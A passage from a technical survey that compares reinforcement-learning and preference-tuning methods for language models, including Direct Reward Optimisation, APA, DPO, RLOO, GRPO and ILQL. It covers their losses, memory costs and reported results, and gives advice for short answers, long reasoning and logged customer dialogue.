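( R(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )².

A score of 0.5 is good on a prompt where S is usually 0.1 and bad on one where it is usually 0.9, so the method needs a separate value for each prompt. KTO, the main alternative for this kind of data, uses one baseline for all the prompts in a batch.

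Richemond and colleagues compared Direct Reward Optimisation with KTO, using T5 models and general requests. With PaLM 2 as judge, Direct Reward Optimisation won 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. They tuned KTO's penalty strength but used a default value for their own method, so the comparison probably doesn't favour theirs. The lead was smaller at 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of it would remain with a much larger model.

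The value network uses up most of the memory saving. Two trained 7-billion-parameter networks and a frozen reference take 238 GB, nearly as much as PPO. In shorter runs, using one network for both the policy and the values cut the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%. A smaller separate network may be a better compromise, since it only has to predict a value from the prompt. One with 1 billion parameters would reduce the total to 142 GB.

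### A squared error in place of the clip

Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment keeps PPO's critic and fresh samples but replaces the clipped ratio. For each token, it minimises

( log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) − Adv(s, a)/β )².

Each token's target probability is therefore the reference probability times exp(Adv/β). The squared error reverses the gradient once the token's probability passes this target, while PPO's clip only removes the gradient.

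The targets generally don't add up to 1, because the loss leaves out the normalising factor Z. In the two-token example with β = 0.5, the target is 0.99 for D and 0.54 for C. The approximation works when advantages are small compared with β, but Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.1, so a token with an advantage of 0.8 would have to become about 3,000 times more likely to reach its target. They argue that advantages average close to zero and that a low learning rate keeps the policy from moving far towards such targets.

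On Stack Exchange questions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached a higher reward with this method than with PPO at a similar distance from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers. In dialogue tests on smaller models, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training, while this method stayed stable. PPO became steadier as the models grew, so the advantage over PPO may be smaller for today's larger models.

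This method needs the same four networks as PPO, so it saves no memory. Its main benefit is a simpler loss with one important setting. It is a poor choice for logged text because the loss doesn't apply to tokens that aren't in the log. Zhu and colleagues saw a large drop in performance on logged text.

### The objection to single-action methods

*ShiQ* objects that single-action methods can't use token-wise rewards even when such rewards are available. Suppose a model makes two function calls, and a program gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. A single-action method uses only the total of 1 and credits both calls equally. A token-level method can credit the first call without rewarding the second. Developers of single-action methods also have to decide whether to average the loss over a response's length, which affects how much long responses count.

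The usual reply, which Ahmadian and colleagues make for preference training, is that most tasks offer only one score for the whole response. If nobody has judged the intermediate steps, treating the response as a single action discards no information about quality.

The objection is stronger for agents that use tools, because a program can often check each step. ShiQ led on function calls, but its variant with one error per response did just as well, so the result is inconclusive. A developer with reliable step rewards should still test a method that can use them before choosing one that ignores them.

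### Preference tuning on short answers

For a developer with 50,000 preference pairs and answers of about 200 tokens, DPO is the natural starting point. It needs 126 GB of memory, but no reward model and no generation during training. One pass over the data takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.8 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above.

RLOO with four samples per prompt would take about 3 GPU-hours, including one pass to train the reward model. Real runs take longer, mainly because of generation, but at this size compute is not a strong reason to avoid RLOO. RLOO beat DPO by 2 to 11 points in all three of Ahmadian and colleagues' comparisons. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that fresh samples help most when the highest-scoring answers are far from the reference model's usual output.

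A sensible plan is therefore to train with DPO first, then try RLOO if the DPO model rarely produces the kind of answer people want. RLOO doesn't need the clip or the propensities if it keeps the KL penalty and uses each batch once. A critic is unlikely to justify another 112 GB of memory for answers this short. If the data contain ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs, Direct Reward Optimisation is a better fit.

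### Long reasoning with a checker

For maths or code with responses of up to 32,000 tokens, a program can replace the reward model. Without a KL penalty, the trainer needs only the policy, which takes 112 GB. The developer should start with group averages, as in GRPO or RLOO, but still limit policy changes, because the 2024 evidence for removing the clip doesn't apply to this setting. DPPO's mask is a good first choice because it blocks large falls in the probability of common tokens, which PPO's clip can allow.

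Generation is likely to take most of the time, so reusing each batch for a few updates is worthwhile. Reuse requires the old probabilities, which the developer can record during generation. An extra pass to recompute them is needed only if differences between the generation and training software cause clipping on the first update.

A critic would double the memory needed for weights and optimiser data. It becomes more useful when the policy can generate only one response per prompt, since there is no group average to use, or when a well-tested critic can shorten generation by scoring unfinished responses.

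### Logged multi-turn dialogue

Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations between customers and human agents, each with a satisfaction score at the end. The agents' words have no recorded probabilities, so standard PPO and GRPO can't train on them. The company should first fine-tune the model on the logged replies, which provides a reasonable reference policy and a baseline for comparison.

The customers' unpredictable replies can bias ShiQ's multi-step loss and any method that applies S to a full conversation. A simple solution is to treat each agent turn as a separate response, with the conversation so far as the prompt and the final satisfaction score as the reward. Direct Reward Optimisation can then average over the customers' later replies like any other noise in the score. This takes about 142 GB with a 1-billion-parameter value network.

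The drawback is that each turn's value assumes the human agents handle the rest of the conversation. The method can therefore undervalue a question that helps only if the model follows it up better than they did. ILQL can look further ahead, and its Q-values average over random replies, but the evidence for using it in dialogue is mixed. Monte Carlo regression beat it on all three conversational tasks in *LMRL Gym*. Zhu and colleagues also found that advantage-weighted regression usually beat ILQL on logged data, although both did poorly with larger models.

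ILQL is worth trying if the company wants something the agents weren't aiming for, such as shorter conversations. In visual dialogue, learned values helped most when the reward favoured behaviour that differed from the behaviour in the log. The developer should test the models in new conversations, because a score on the old ones doesn't measure how customers will respond to different questions.
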